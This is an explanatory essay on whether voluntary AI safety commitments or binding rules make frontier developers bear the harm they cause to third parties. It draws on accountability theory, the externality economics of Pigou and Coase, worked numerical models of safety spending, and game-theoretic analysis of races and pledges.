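# Voluntary AI safety commitments and binding rules: which of them makes developers account for the harm they cause to others

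## What voluntary commitments, binding rules and external harms are

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make many public promises about safety, such as a promise to test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Most of these are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law requires them and no outside body can penalise a company for breaking them. A binding rule is a legal duty that a regulator or court can enforce against a company whether or not the company agreed to it. Much of the debate about voluntary commitments and binding rules is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

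In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a new voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Axios journalist Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The European Union and California have passed laws.

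Critics of voluntary commitments say that they let a company hold itself accountable but give nobody else a way to do so, and that they don't change the company's incentives. These critics want rules that make developers pay for the damage their products do to other people. Their argument depends on two ideas that people use loosely, external harm and accountability.

### Harm that the price leaves out

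Suppose a small firm pays for an AI bookkeeping assistant that gets the firm's tax totals wrong. The firm bears the loss. It eventually notices, cancels the subscription and warns others, so the developer loses revenue.

Suppose a fraudster pays for a language model and uses it to write thousands of phishing messages, each fitted to its target. The fraudster is satisfied with the product, and a pensioner who loses her savings to the scam is not the developer's customer, so she cannot respond by cancelling a subscription. Her loss is an external harm, or externality, which is harm from a product that falls on people other than its maker and buyer and is not reflected in its price. To internalise the harm is to make the party that causes it bear the cost, so that the party takes it into account in its decisions. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter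 on how to regulate frontier AI, lists personalised phishing as a present-day risk. It also lists deepfake pornography, which usually depicts someone other than the person using the tool.

Customers discipline the bookkeeping product because the injured party is also the paying party. Even there the discipline is patchy. A customer has to notice the fault, trace it to the product and have somewhere else to go, and people who use a free chatbot, or a tool that their employer chose, have less to withhold. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) examines the argument of Hoffman and Beato for "permissionless innovation", on which customers in effect sit in judgement and refuse to deal with developers whose systems perform badly. The paper calls this view naive and offers social media as the counterexample. With phishing the trouble goes deeper, since better information would not help at all. A perfectly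 informed fraudster buys whichever model writes the best bait. (How much safety a developer buys when it escapes such costs is a matter of calculation, and the next section does the sum.)

### What accountability requires

The usual definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is about the institutions of the European Union, but most of its analysis applies elsewhere. He describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever hears the actor's account, such as a court, parliament, auditor or professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

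Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible sanctions. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require possible sanctions, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the broader word "consequences", because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone can still secure redress, and bad publicity can end a career. Transparency is also insufficient under his definition, because a company that publishes a report addresses no particular forum, and nobody has to examine the report.

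From these elements come five questions that one can put to any safety instrument:

1. Who answers for the conduct: the company as a whole, a named executive, or nobody in particular?
2. To whom? Is there a forum, and is it independent of the company?
3. Must the company inform that forum and explain itself, or may it choose when and what to tell?
4. Can the forum question the company and judge it against a standard that the company cannot rewrite on its own?
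5. What can happen to the company if the judgement goes against it?

The clause about rewriting is an addition to Bovens, who was thinking of officials working under statutes. It matters here because AI developers often write the standard themselves.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies a similar but shorter test, covering information, debate and judgement, to six arrangements for governing AI. Rost rates the American regime for AI in medical devices "strong" on accountability because manufacturers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees debate it, and the Food and Drug Administration can recall a product. Frontier developers' voluntary commitments are rated "failing". These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost points out, and other raters might disagree about borderline cases.

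Accountability differs from internalising costs, and an instrument can deliver one without the other. An executive might answer every question from a parliamentary committee and face harsh criticism, yet pay nothing towards the damage. A tax on expected harm would add the damage to the company's costs without requiring anyone to explain anything. Bovens would call the tax a form of control, a wider category than accountability. Critics of voluntary commitments generally want developers both to be accountable and to bear the costs of the harm.

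### Accountable to oneself, accountable to others

In one sense, a company can be accountable to itself. A chapter by Bovens (2005) allowed that the forum to which an actor answers might be God or the actor's own conscience, and his 2007 article credits the idea of personal accountability to a 1996 paper by Sinclair. His later article *Two Concepts of Accountability* more clearly distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality we praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can call an actor to account. When a developer says it holds itself accountable, it is claiming the virtue, but its critics are asking about the mechanism.

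No single author seems to have been the first to raise this distinction against AI developers. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) makes an early version of the argument by comparing AI with medicine. Doctors have ethical principles too, but they also face malpractice law, licensing and professional boards, and the paper argues that such outside sanctions are key to making people follow a code. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, objected that voluntary safeguards were not enough and that "what we need is accountability", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards*. A year later Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI board members, argued in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* took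 up their argument and added that profit can weaken even sincere intentions.

### The range of instruments

The table lists the seven kinds of instrument that recur in the debate, roughly from weakest to strongest. A stronger instrument leaves the company less control over the outcome.

| Instrument | What it is | Who outside the company can impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | General statements of values, such as fairness or safety | Nobody, apart from public opinion |
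| Joint pledges | Promises that several companies make together, often at a government's invitation | Nobody directly |
| Company safety policies | A developer's own document on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them | Nobody directly, unless a law refers to the policy |
| Codes backed by law | Detailed practices that a company can follow to show that it meets a legal duty | A regulator, under the law behind the code |
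| Disclosure laws | A duty to publish policies, test results or incidents | A regulator or prosecutor, for failing to publish and sometimes for breaking the published policy |
| Licensing | A requirement to get permission before building or selling | A regulator, which can refuse |
| Liability | A duty to compensate people whom the product harms | A court, at the suit of the injured |

The first three rows are self-governance, in which companies write, interpret and enforce their own rules. Codes backed by law are co-regulation, in which industry writes or administers the detailed rules and the state can enforce them.

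Voluntary commitments and binding rules can overlap, as they do in company safety policies. Twelve developers had published such a policy by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) appeared. The paper concludes that the policies work better as tools for a company's internal use than as a means for outsiders to hold it to account. The EU and California have since built on these policies. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and supplying its policy to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write and publish their own policies, and an outside body can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those policies, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

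"Voluntary" can mean that a company is free to join a commitment, or that it is also free to leave afterwards. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), a game theory study, defends commitments that companies enter freely but are then bound by, with sanctions for those who break them. Most AI pledges have no such sanctions, so the model's good results can't be assumed to apply to them.

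The order at the top of the table is also contestable. Licensing can stop a dangerous product before anyone gets hurt, which liability can do only by deterrence. But a licence does not make the developer pay for harm that an approved product later causes. Liability does, at least when the victim can prove the case and the developer can pay. Licensing also has drawbacks. BBB National Programs' *Spilling the Tea on AI Accountability* records that, in comments American officials gathered on AI accountability, some civil society groups backed broad licensing of high-risk models and others warned that it would raise barriers to entry. The table puts liability last, as someone who cares most about internalising costs would, but someone who fears irreversible accidents may prefer to end with licensing.

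### The critics' argument

Put as steps, the case against relying on voluntary commitments runs like this:

1. AI products impose costs on people who neither make nor buy them, and market incentives alone will probably lead developers to spend too little on safety. Schuett and colleagues hold this.
2. Where a pledge has no penalties and no watchdog, only the company can enforce it. Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, called the result a "handshake agreement". She is head of public policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.
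3. A company that gives out information but faces no possible consequence is not accountable to anyone. This is Bovens's definition applied to companies.
4. Commercial pressure will then tend to win. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, make the point about disclosure: with no deadlines, little compels a company to put transparency ahead of a fiercely competitive product cycle.
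5. Government can supply what is missing, either by reducing the harm directly or by making developers internalise it. Schuett and colleagues consider such intervention necessary.

Therefore developers will account for the harm they do to others only under binding rules.

The external-harm premise is hard to deny, and most people would accept the wording of the definitional one. The argument depends mainly on the claim that commercial pressure will override voluntary commitments. That claim assumes the informal consequences of a broken promise are small, and Bovens himself counts informal consequences. A reader who replied to the Center for AI Safety newsletter listed several. A company that drops a commitment looks untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators. It may face claims for deceptive advertising or for misleading shareholders, and a large organisation finds it hard to dismantle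 established teams and procedures. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* stressed one of these consequences, action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, against companies that mislead the public.

The FTC has already used this power against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsupported claims about their AI products. But a rule against deception chiefly protects people who relied on what a company told them, and the pensioner in the phishing example relied on no company's claims. Deception law can therefore restore market pressure on companies to avoid harming their customers, but it does much less about external harm, where the critics' case is strongest.

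Even if pledges fall short, a given law may not do better. A fine changes little if it is small compared with the profit from a risky release or the damage it causes, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have limited expertise and access to information.

### The defenders' argument

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue first that new capabilities arrive faster than agencies can write rules, a point made in BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). The organisation runs industry self-regulation schemes and so has a stake in the matter, but even it wants independent bodies to check companies against published standards and does not defend unchecked promises. However, law is slow partly because legislators have to hear many views and answer to voters, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*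 points out. A company that moves faster by skipping that process leaves out the people who bear the external harm.

The better argument for voluntary commitments is that developers know their systems and many safety practices are still new. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers are best placed to invent new practices. They also accept the case for flexibility, since detailed rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. But they conclude that governments should begin by making broad principles mandatory, monitor compliance closely, and move towards specific rules as knowledge grows. A duty can be binding without being detailed, so the need for flexibility is a stronger argument against setting detailed rules too early than against binding rules in general.

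Finally, defenders present commitments as preparation for later law. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) asked companies for "if-then" commitments, stating which safety measures they would take if a model showed a given dangerous capability. These would serve until regulation was ready, and regulators could then draw on the best of them to set standards for everyone. The same paper called for legal liability, so it evidently treated commitments and liability as compatible. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, suggests that commitments can also inform what judges treat as negligence, meaning harm that results from less than reasonable care.

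Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the September 2026 accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. But the White House was already considering whether to give the accord legal force when the companies signed it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

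## How much safety a developer buys when others bear the harm

Economists have a standard model of how much a business spends to prevent accidents. Shavell (2005) describes it in *Liability for Accidents* and credits the basic results to a 1973 paper by Brown. Shavell's examples include motorists and people who use explosives, but the model also applies to AI developers with one small change.

Suppose a developer spends x on safety before it releases a model. This amount, which economists call the level of care, covers testing, filters, security and the staff to run them. The model then causes harm worth H with probability p(x). More care lowers this probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, because a sensible developer takes the most cost-effective precautions first. The expected harm is p(x) times H, which is the average loss per release over many releases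 like this one.

Society pays for the safety and also suffers the harm, so it does best where the total is smallest:

x + p(x)·H

The developer pays for all of the safety but usually for only part of the harm. Call its share s, a number between 0 and 1. The developer minimises

x + s·p(x)·H

Shavell's version has no s, because he compares legal rules under which the injurer pays either the whole loss or none of it.

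To find each minimum, differentiate with respect to x and set the result to zero. Writing p′(x) for the change in the probability per extra dollar, which is negative, gives two conditions:

- Society: −p′(x)·H = 1
- Developer: −s·p′(x)·H = 1

Society should keep spending on safety until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of expected harm. The developer stops when the last dollar saves the developer itself one dollar. If it bears a twentieth of the harm, it stops while a dollar spent on safety still prevents $20 of expected harm, $19 of which would have fallen on other people.

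Several things lower s, the developer's share of the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when it falls on third parties. When a pensioner loses her savings to a phishing message, the developer bears almost none of the loss.

### The model with numbers

This example uses invented figures to show how large the gap can be. A developer that spends nothing on safety has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and every $7 million or so it spends halves that chance. The probability of harm is p(x) = 0.1·exp(−x/10) and the size of the harm is H = 10,000, where x is safety spending and both x and H are in millions of dollars.

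Society's condition becomes 100·exp(−x/10) = 1, so the best level of care is x = 10·ln(100), or about $46 million, which leaves a 0.1% chance of harm. For a developer that bears 5% of the harm, the condition is 5·exp(−x/10) = 1, so it spends 10·ln(5), or about $16 million. The chance of harm is then 2%, and expected harm rises from $10 million to $200 million. The developer saves about $30 million in safety spending, while other people's expected losses rise by about $180 million.

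| Share of harm the developer bears | Safety spending ($ million) | Chance of harm | Expected harm ($ million) | Safety spending plus expected harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 16 | 2% | 200 | 216 |
| 20% | 30 | 0.5% | 50 | 80 |
| 50% | 39 | 0.2% | 20 | 59 |
| 100% | 46 | 0.1% | 10 | 56 |

Raising the developer's share of the harm from 5% to 20% removes about 85% of the avoidable cost, while raising it from 50% to 100% saves only another $3 million. At a share of 1% or less, the developer spends nothing on safety.

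### What a pledge adds to the sum

Suppose the same developer, still bearing 5% of the harm, publicly promises to spend the $46 million that society would want. If it keeps the promise, it pays $46 million for safety and $0.5 million for its share of the expected harm, or $46.5 million in total. If it breaks the promise and goes back to spending $16 million, its share of the expected harm rises to $10 million, for a total of about $26 million. Keeping the promise therefore costs it about $20.5 million more than breaking it.

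The promise does not change the cost of safety, the odds of an accident, the size of the harm or the developer's share of it. A developer that cares only about its costs will therefore still spend $16 million on safety after making the promise.

A penalty for breaking the pledge does add a term to the developer's costs. If the developer expects to be caught with probability q and then lose F, it keeps the pledge only when q·F exceeds $20.5 million. With a 10% chance of being caught, F has to be more than $205 million. The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty, and safety spending is hard to see from outside. A fixed penalty also doesn't encourage partial compliance, because a developer that is going to break the pledge may as well cut its safety spending all the way to $16 million.

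The penalty F can be a fine, but customers, staff and investors can also penalize a developer for breaking a promise. How well each group does so depends on what it can see and whether the harm affects it.

Business customers have a direct interest in safety when accidents damage their own trade. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even though it is not liable for anything. But the provider has to bargain over its fee with each firm and collects only part of what its safety work is worth to them. It may therefore invest less than would maximize the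 industry's total profit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, and his main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the model supports market discipline mainly for faults that damage a paying customer's reputation.

Staff may be more effective because they work inside the company and can see whether the promised tests took place. They are likely to notice a broken pledge, so the threatened loss need not be very large to deter the developer. The developer would keep the pledge if breaking it were certain to drive away researchers who would cost more than $20.5 million to replace, but this depends on the researchers caring enough to leave.

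Evidence on how investors and general reputation penalize firms comes from pollution, where the victims, as with phishing, are mostly not the firm's customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the market value companies lost after breaking environmental laws with the legal penalties they faced. The two were about the same size, so little of the loss can be attributed to reputational damage. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, studied newer cases and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Wehrly, who worked on both papers, concludes that legal penalties have to deter more where reputation deters little. These studies cover polluters that broke the law, and an AI company that depends on scarce researchers and public trust may be more exposed to reputational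 damage. Still, they are evidence against assuming that such damage alone will amount to a penalty of $205 million.

### Pigou's tax

The idea that the state should make people account for the harm they cause to others comes from the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. His central case, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), is a person A who provides a paid service to B and in doing so helps or hurts other people, who can't be made to pay for the benefit or can't claim compensation for the harm. In the phishing case, the developer is A, the fraudster is B and the pensioner is one of the others.

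Pigou's examples include rabbits that overrun a neighbour's land from an estate kept for shooting, and alcohol sales, which create costs for police and prisons. Factory smoke damages buildings and vegetables and raises everyone's laundry bills. He treats spending on smoke prevention as an investment that benefits the whole town, though nobody pays the factory for it. A developer's spending on safety also benefits people who don't pay the developer for it.

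He saw that a better contract between A and B would not help, because the injured person is not a party to it. The state could close the gap with "bounties and taxes", paying for uncompensated services and charging for uncompensated harm.

In the worked example, the right tax equals the expected harm to outsiders, which is 95% of p(x)·H. A developer that spends $16 million on safety would owe $190 million, and one that spends $46 million would owe $9.5 million. The developer's safety spending, its own 5% of the expected harm and the tax add up to x + p(x)·H, so minimising its own costs also minimises the total cost to society. This works only if the tax falls as safety spending rises. A flat levy of $190 million on every new model would raise revenue and might stop some releases, but the developer would still spend $16 million on safety because the levy would be the same whatever it spent.

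Taxing risk is therefore harder than taxing something that is metered. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Utilities already record that use, and the strain on local grids is one of the external harms that concern Faivre and Cen. The tax would do nothing about phishing, because a carefully tested model and a carelessly tested one can use the same amount of power.

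Faivre and Cen also favor using the tax system because governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and because the money could pay for regulators. They concede that the revenue does not go to the injured unless the law directs it there, and that a firm may treat the tax as a fee and continue as before. In Pigou's scheme, it can be acceptable for the firm to continue, because if the tax matches the damage and the firm still chooses to pay it, the activity is worth more to the firm than the damage it causes.

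### Coase's bargain

Forty years later, the economist Ronald Coase challenged this whole approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that harm is reciprocal because protecting B from A harms A, so the question is which harm to avoid.

He used the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm and eat the crops. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year, and three destroy six. Crops sell for $1 a ton, so the third steer destroys $3 worth. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he counts that $3 as a cost of keeping the animal. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and he forgoes that money by keeping it. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so bargaining leads to the same herd size under both rules, and the law determines only who pays whom.

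In its modern form, the Coase theorem is that if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, resources go to efficient uses no matter how the law first distributes the rights (Medema, 2020).

In the worked example, raising care from $16 million to $46 million costs the developer $20.5 million and spares outsiders about $180 million of expected harm. Both sides would gain from a bargain in which the outsiders paid the developer any sum between those two figures, without government action.

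Coase recognised that real bargains take time and money, because people have to find each other, explain their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Each of these steps breaks down for the victims of misused AI. The pensioner does not know that a fraudster will target her, or which company's model he will use. If 50 million households shared the $180 million benefit equally, each would gain less than $4, too little to justify the time spent bargaining, and a household that refused to contribute would be protected anyway. Nobody outside the developer could easily check that it had spent the money on safety. Offering payment might also tempt a developer to threaten more harm than it intended. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd for this reason, though Coase regarded this as a manoeuvre before the final deal.

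Bargaining can fail to secure extra safety even between businesses that know each other. The firms in Tsoy's model can be collectively willing to pay the provider for more safety, but they do not end up paying because each negotiates its own fee.

Coase thought that economists tended to overrate regulation, that officials are fallible and open to political pressure, and that doing nothing often costs least. But he thought government action was especially likely to help when smoke affects a large number of people, because private solutions then cost the most. Harm from widely available AI is much more like smoke than like his example of cattle straying onto a neighbor's crops, because it can also affect many people.

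Coase's point that harm is reciprocal also holds when bargaining fails, because someone other than the developer may be able to prevent the harm at lower cost. A bank that delays suspicious transfers, for example, may stop a scam more cheaply than a developer can. In Shavell's fuller model, where victims choose precautions too, victims who are certain of full compensation have no reason to take any. Making developers bear external harm therefore does not mean that they should take every precaution themselves.

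### Benefits that developers do not collect

AI also benefits people who never pay for it, and critics of heavier charges ask why developers should bear all the harm when they keep so little of the benefit. The best-known evidence comes from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) concluded that producers captured only a minuscule part of the gains from technological advances between 1948 and 2001. NBER's summary of his work, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, puts the figure at about 2.2%. Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists American technologies that received liability waivers, including the COVID vaccine, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers. Ball fears that the threat of lawsuits could halt the software industry's dynamism.

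Shavell distinguishes the level of care from the level of activity. For an AI developer, the first is how careful to be with a given model, and the second is whether to release it, or how widely. Benefits to other people matter a great deal to the release decision. They affect the right level of care only where safety work itself destroys some of them, for instance by delaying a useful product. In the worked example, $16 million would be the right level of care only if every extra million spent on safety destroyed $19 million of other people's benefits. If every extra million destroyed $1 million of those benefits, the right level would fall only from $46 million to $39 million.

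The objection is strongest for the release decision. Suppose a model is worth $2 billion to society as a whole and the developer, like Nordhaus's average innovator, collects 2.2% of that, or $44 million. If the developer bears 5% of the harm, its costs are $26 million and it releases the model. If it bears all of the harm, its costs are $56 million even with the best level of care, so it drops a product that would have left society nearly $2 billion better off.

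A waiver gets the product released but leaves expected harm at $200 million. Pigou's other instrument, a subsidy, would do better: a grant of a little over $12 million, paid on release to a developer that still bears the full harm, would bring the product out with expected harm of only $10 million. Finding the money and choosing the right products would be a serious practical difficulty for the government. Pigou ranked fundamental scientific research and the improvement of inventions as the most important services that go unpaid, but this is a reason to subsidise good inventions and does not justify leaving their risks uncharged.

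It also matters who receives the uncollected benefits. Nordhaus found that most of them go to consumers, who chose to buy. Weil, in a 2024 post for LawAI, a legal research institute, observes that AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of greater capability, while third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk. Both can be right. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models cyber risk and shows that if outsiders suffer losses and receive no benefits, the socially best amount of deployment is never more than the firm would choose, and can be zero. Adding outside benefits to the model would raise that amount, but nobody has measured these benefits or the losses well enough to say by how much.

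### Harms that are hard to price

Pigou's tax requires someone to estimate the expected harm, p(x)·H, and for AI the estimates are poor. Faivre and Cen find a problem with estimating each of the main harms. Misinformation is too diffuse to trace to particular outputs, the damage from a privacy breach may stay hidden for years, nobody can forecast which of a model's hacking abilities criminals will use, and estimates of catastrophic risk are speculative by nature. Faivre and Cen also suggest that some harms to rights, such as discrimination, may be poor candidates for taxation.

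Charging developers for the harm they cause can be much better than not charging them, even if the charge is inaccurate. If the government in the worked example underestimated the harm by half, the developer would spend $39 million on safety, as if it bore 50% of the harm. The mistake would cost society $3 million, compared with the $160 million lost when the developer bears 5%. If the government estimated twice the true harm, safety spending would rise to $53 million, and about $2 million of that would be wasted. So the argument for charging developers doesn't depend on a precise estimate, at least when the charge affects only how much they spend on safety. An excessive charge can do more damage by stopping useful releases, and an estimate of catastrophic risk could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

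Another way around the difficulty is to charge developers after harm happens. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil compares AI with carbon. A tax suits carbon because economists can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk, but no one can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, he expects that it will be hard to know beforehand how much a laboratory's decision adds to the risk, but that harm, once it happens, will often be traceable to a system and its makers. A court that charges for harm afterwards has to measure only what happened, although this works only if the developer can pay.

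### Developers who care, or fear for themselves

The model so far leaves out any concern the developer has for strangers, which is unfair to many people who work on AI safety. Suppose the developer counts a dollar of other people's losses as only ten cents of its own. Because it bears 5% of the harm itself, it then acts as if it bore 14.5%, spends about $27 million on safety and cuts expected harm from $200 million to $69 million. The cost of keeping the pledge, after allowing for this concern, falls to about $11 million. A promise from such a company is therefore worth more than the same promise from an indifferent one.

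Outsiders can't see how much weight a developer gives to the harm it causes others. They have to judge this from its conduct, and the weight may shrink when management changes or a competitor gets ahead. A legal duty adds little burden for developers that care about this harm, because they already do much of what the duty requires, and it constrains the rest.

Developers may also spend on safety because they fear for their own lives, which is an unusual motive in an industry. Lawfare reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction at between 10% and 25%, and that the median answer in a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts was 5%. An executive who believes this has a strong reason to want the company's models to be safe, but the executive's own life is a very small part of the loss. If a founder would give up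 $1 billion to stay alive, and the link between spending and risk is the same as before, the founder would spend about $23 million on safety and accept a 1% chance of killing everyone. A society that counted the other eight billion people would want to spend far more.

Fear of extinction also gives developers no reason to prevent smaller harms. A model that writes convincing phishing messages, for example, does not endanger its developer's executives.

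## Models of when a pledge holds and when it fails

A developer without competitors only has to weigh the cost of safety against its own share of the harm. Competition can make a pledge too expensive to keep, even for a developer that wants to keep it, once a rival spends less on safety. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show when that happens.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to build their next model safely or unsafely. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with A's first.

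| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is unsafe** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B is safe, developer A earns 3 by being safe and 4 by being unsafe. If B is unsafe, A earns 1 by being safe and 2 by being unsafe. A therefore earns more by being unsafe whatever B does, so game theorists call being unsafe A's dominant strategy. B is in the same position. In this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both developers end up with 2, although both would have earned 3 if both had been safe.

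If both developers promise to be safe but breaking the promise brings no penalty, the payoffs in the table stay the same and unsafe development remains dominant. If a breach always brings a penalty F, unsafe development yields 4 − F against a safe rival and 2 − F against an unsafe one, so any penalty above 1 makes safe development dominant. As with a single developer, the penalty has to be larger if the breach may go unnoticed.

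*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing adds to risks that the racer also faces and the prize may be smaller than it looks. If the extra risk cuts the lone unsafe developer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, each developer prefers to be safe when it expects the other to be safe, and unsafe when it doesn't. An unenforced pledge can work in this game, called a stag hunt, because each developer needs only a reason to trust the other. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) points out that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races both as prisoner's dilemmas and as stag hunts.

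The payoffs in the table may also be too favourable to pledges, because both developers gain when both are safe. That is plausible for an accident that would discredit the whole industry, but much less so for phishing. Both developers might earn 3 by ignoring phishing and 2 by paying to prevent it, and they would then have no reason to make a pledge. An agreement between developers therefore protects outsiders only where the developers' interests coincide with theirs.

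### Repeated play and what rivals can see

Developers release one model after another, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each stays safe until the other is unsafe, then stays unsafe forever. A developer that cheats earns 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round.

Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It is lower if the developer is impatient or thinks the game may end. Staying safe is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so staying safe is worth at least as much as cheating when δ is one half or more. This result requires that neither developer know which round will be the last. In a known final round, a developer would have nothing to lose by cheating, and its rival would foresee this and cheat in the round before.

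This result assumes that each developer sees a breach as soon as the round ends. If a cheat can earn 4 for two rounds before the other side finds out, δ has to be at least 0.71, and with four rounds it has to be at least 0.84. If the other side has only a 10% chance of noticing in each round, and can't infer the breach from its own falling profits, δ has to be at least 0.91. Competitors can't see most of a developer's safety testing, so this kind of self-enforcement is hard to achieve. False alarms are also a problem, because a developer that wrongly suspects its rival will end the cooperation. Dasdan proves a condition for a similar arrangement with many players but leaves false alarms as an open question.

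Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more realistic version. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose racing at full speed makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. Keeping to the pace of safety research would lower that growth by 10 percentage points. The firms do better by keeping to that pace than by racing only if racing brings a risk equivalent to at least a 10% chance of disaster each year.

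When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. When the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, and a pledge might help the firms settle on the better one. But if a firm can hide its new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

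The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. In the example, they would keep racing at a 3% annual risk of disaster even if the disaster killed thousands of other people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even more pessimistic. Its players race however large the catastrophe would be, because it assumes they see coming second as a practically unlimited loss. Whether shared danger restrains a race depends on how bad the players think it would be to lose.

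### What a firm will do to avoid a law

Much of the theory of voluntary commitments comes from the economics of pollution, where the threat is often that government may legislate if voluntary action falls short.

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, built what became a standard model of it. A firm accepts a voluntary agreement if it costs no more than the firm expects to pay otherwise. If the firm would do nothing without a law, and C(a) is the cost of protection at level a, the condition is

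C(a) ≤ p·C(L)

where L is the level that the law would require and p is the probability that it passes.

As a simplified example, suppose that reaching level a costs the firm a², and that the law would require a level of 10, which costs 100. If the law has a 25% chance of passing, the firm expects to pay 25, so it will accept a voluntary level of at most 5. If the chance falls to 4%, it expects to pay 4 and accepts at most 2.

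This is a respectable argument for voluntary agreements. A 25% chance of a law requiring a level of 10 gives an average of 2.5, but the firm will agree to as much as 5 for certain, because the last few steps towards 10 cost the most. If each unit of protection is worth 20 to society, the best level is 10, and officials do better by accepting anything above about 1.3 than by waiting to see whether the law passes. They would settle for even less if the model counted the cost of getting a law passed. The agreement could fall anywhere between 1.3 and 5, depending on who bargains better.

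The companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), found that a strong enough threat makes the socially best level possible, though not guaranteed. It also found that agreements are less likely when several firms are involved, since each hopes the others will do enough to prevent legislation. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) considered an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax, and concluded that some firms would still have reason to take part despite this free-riding.

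The result depends on the threat of a law continuing after the firm signs. A firm that agreed to 5 because it feared a law has no reason to stay at 5 once it thinks no law is coming, unless the agreement itself is enforceable. The result also depends on how p is determined. Segerson and Miceli's model takes p as given, but in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), officials can raise p by working harder for the law. A firm can then weaken the threat by acting first. If it adopts a level of 3 on its own in the example above, the gain to society from passing the law falls from 100 to 49, and officials have about half as much reason to push for it.

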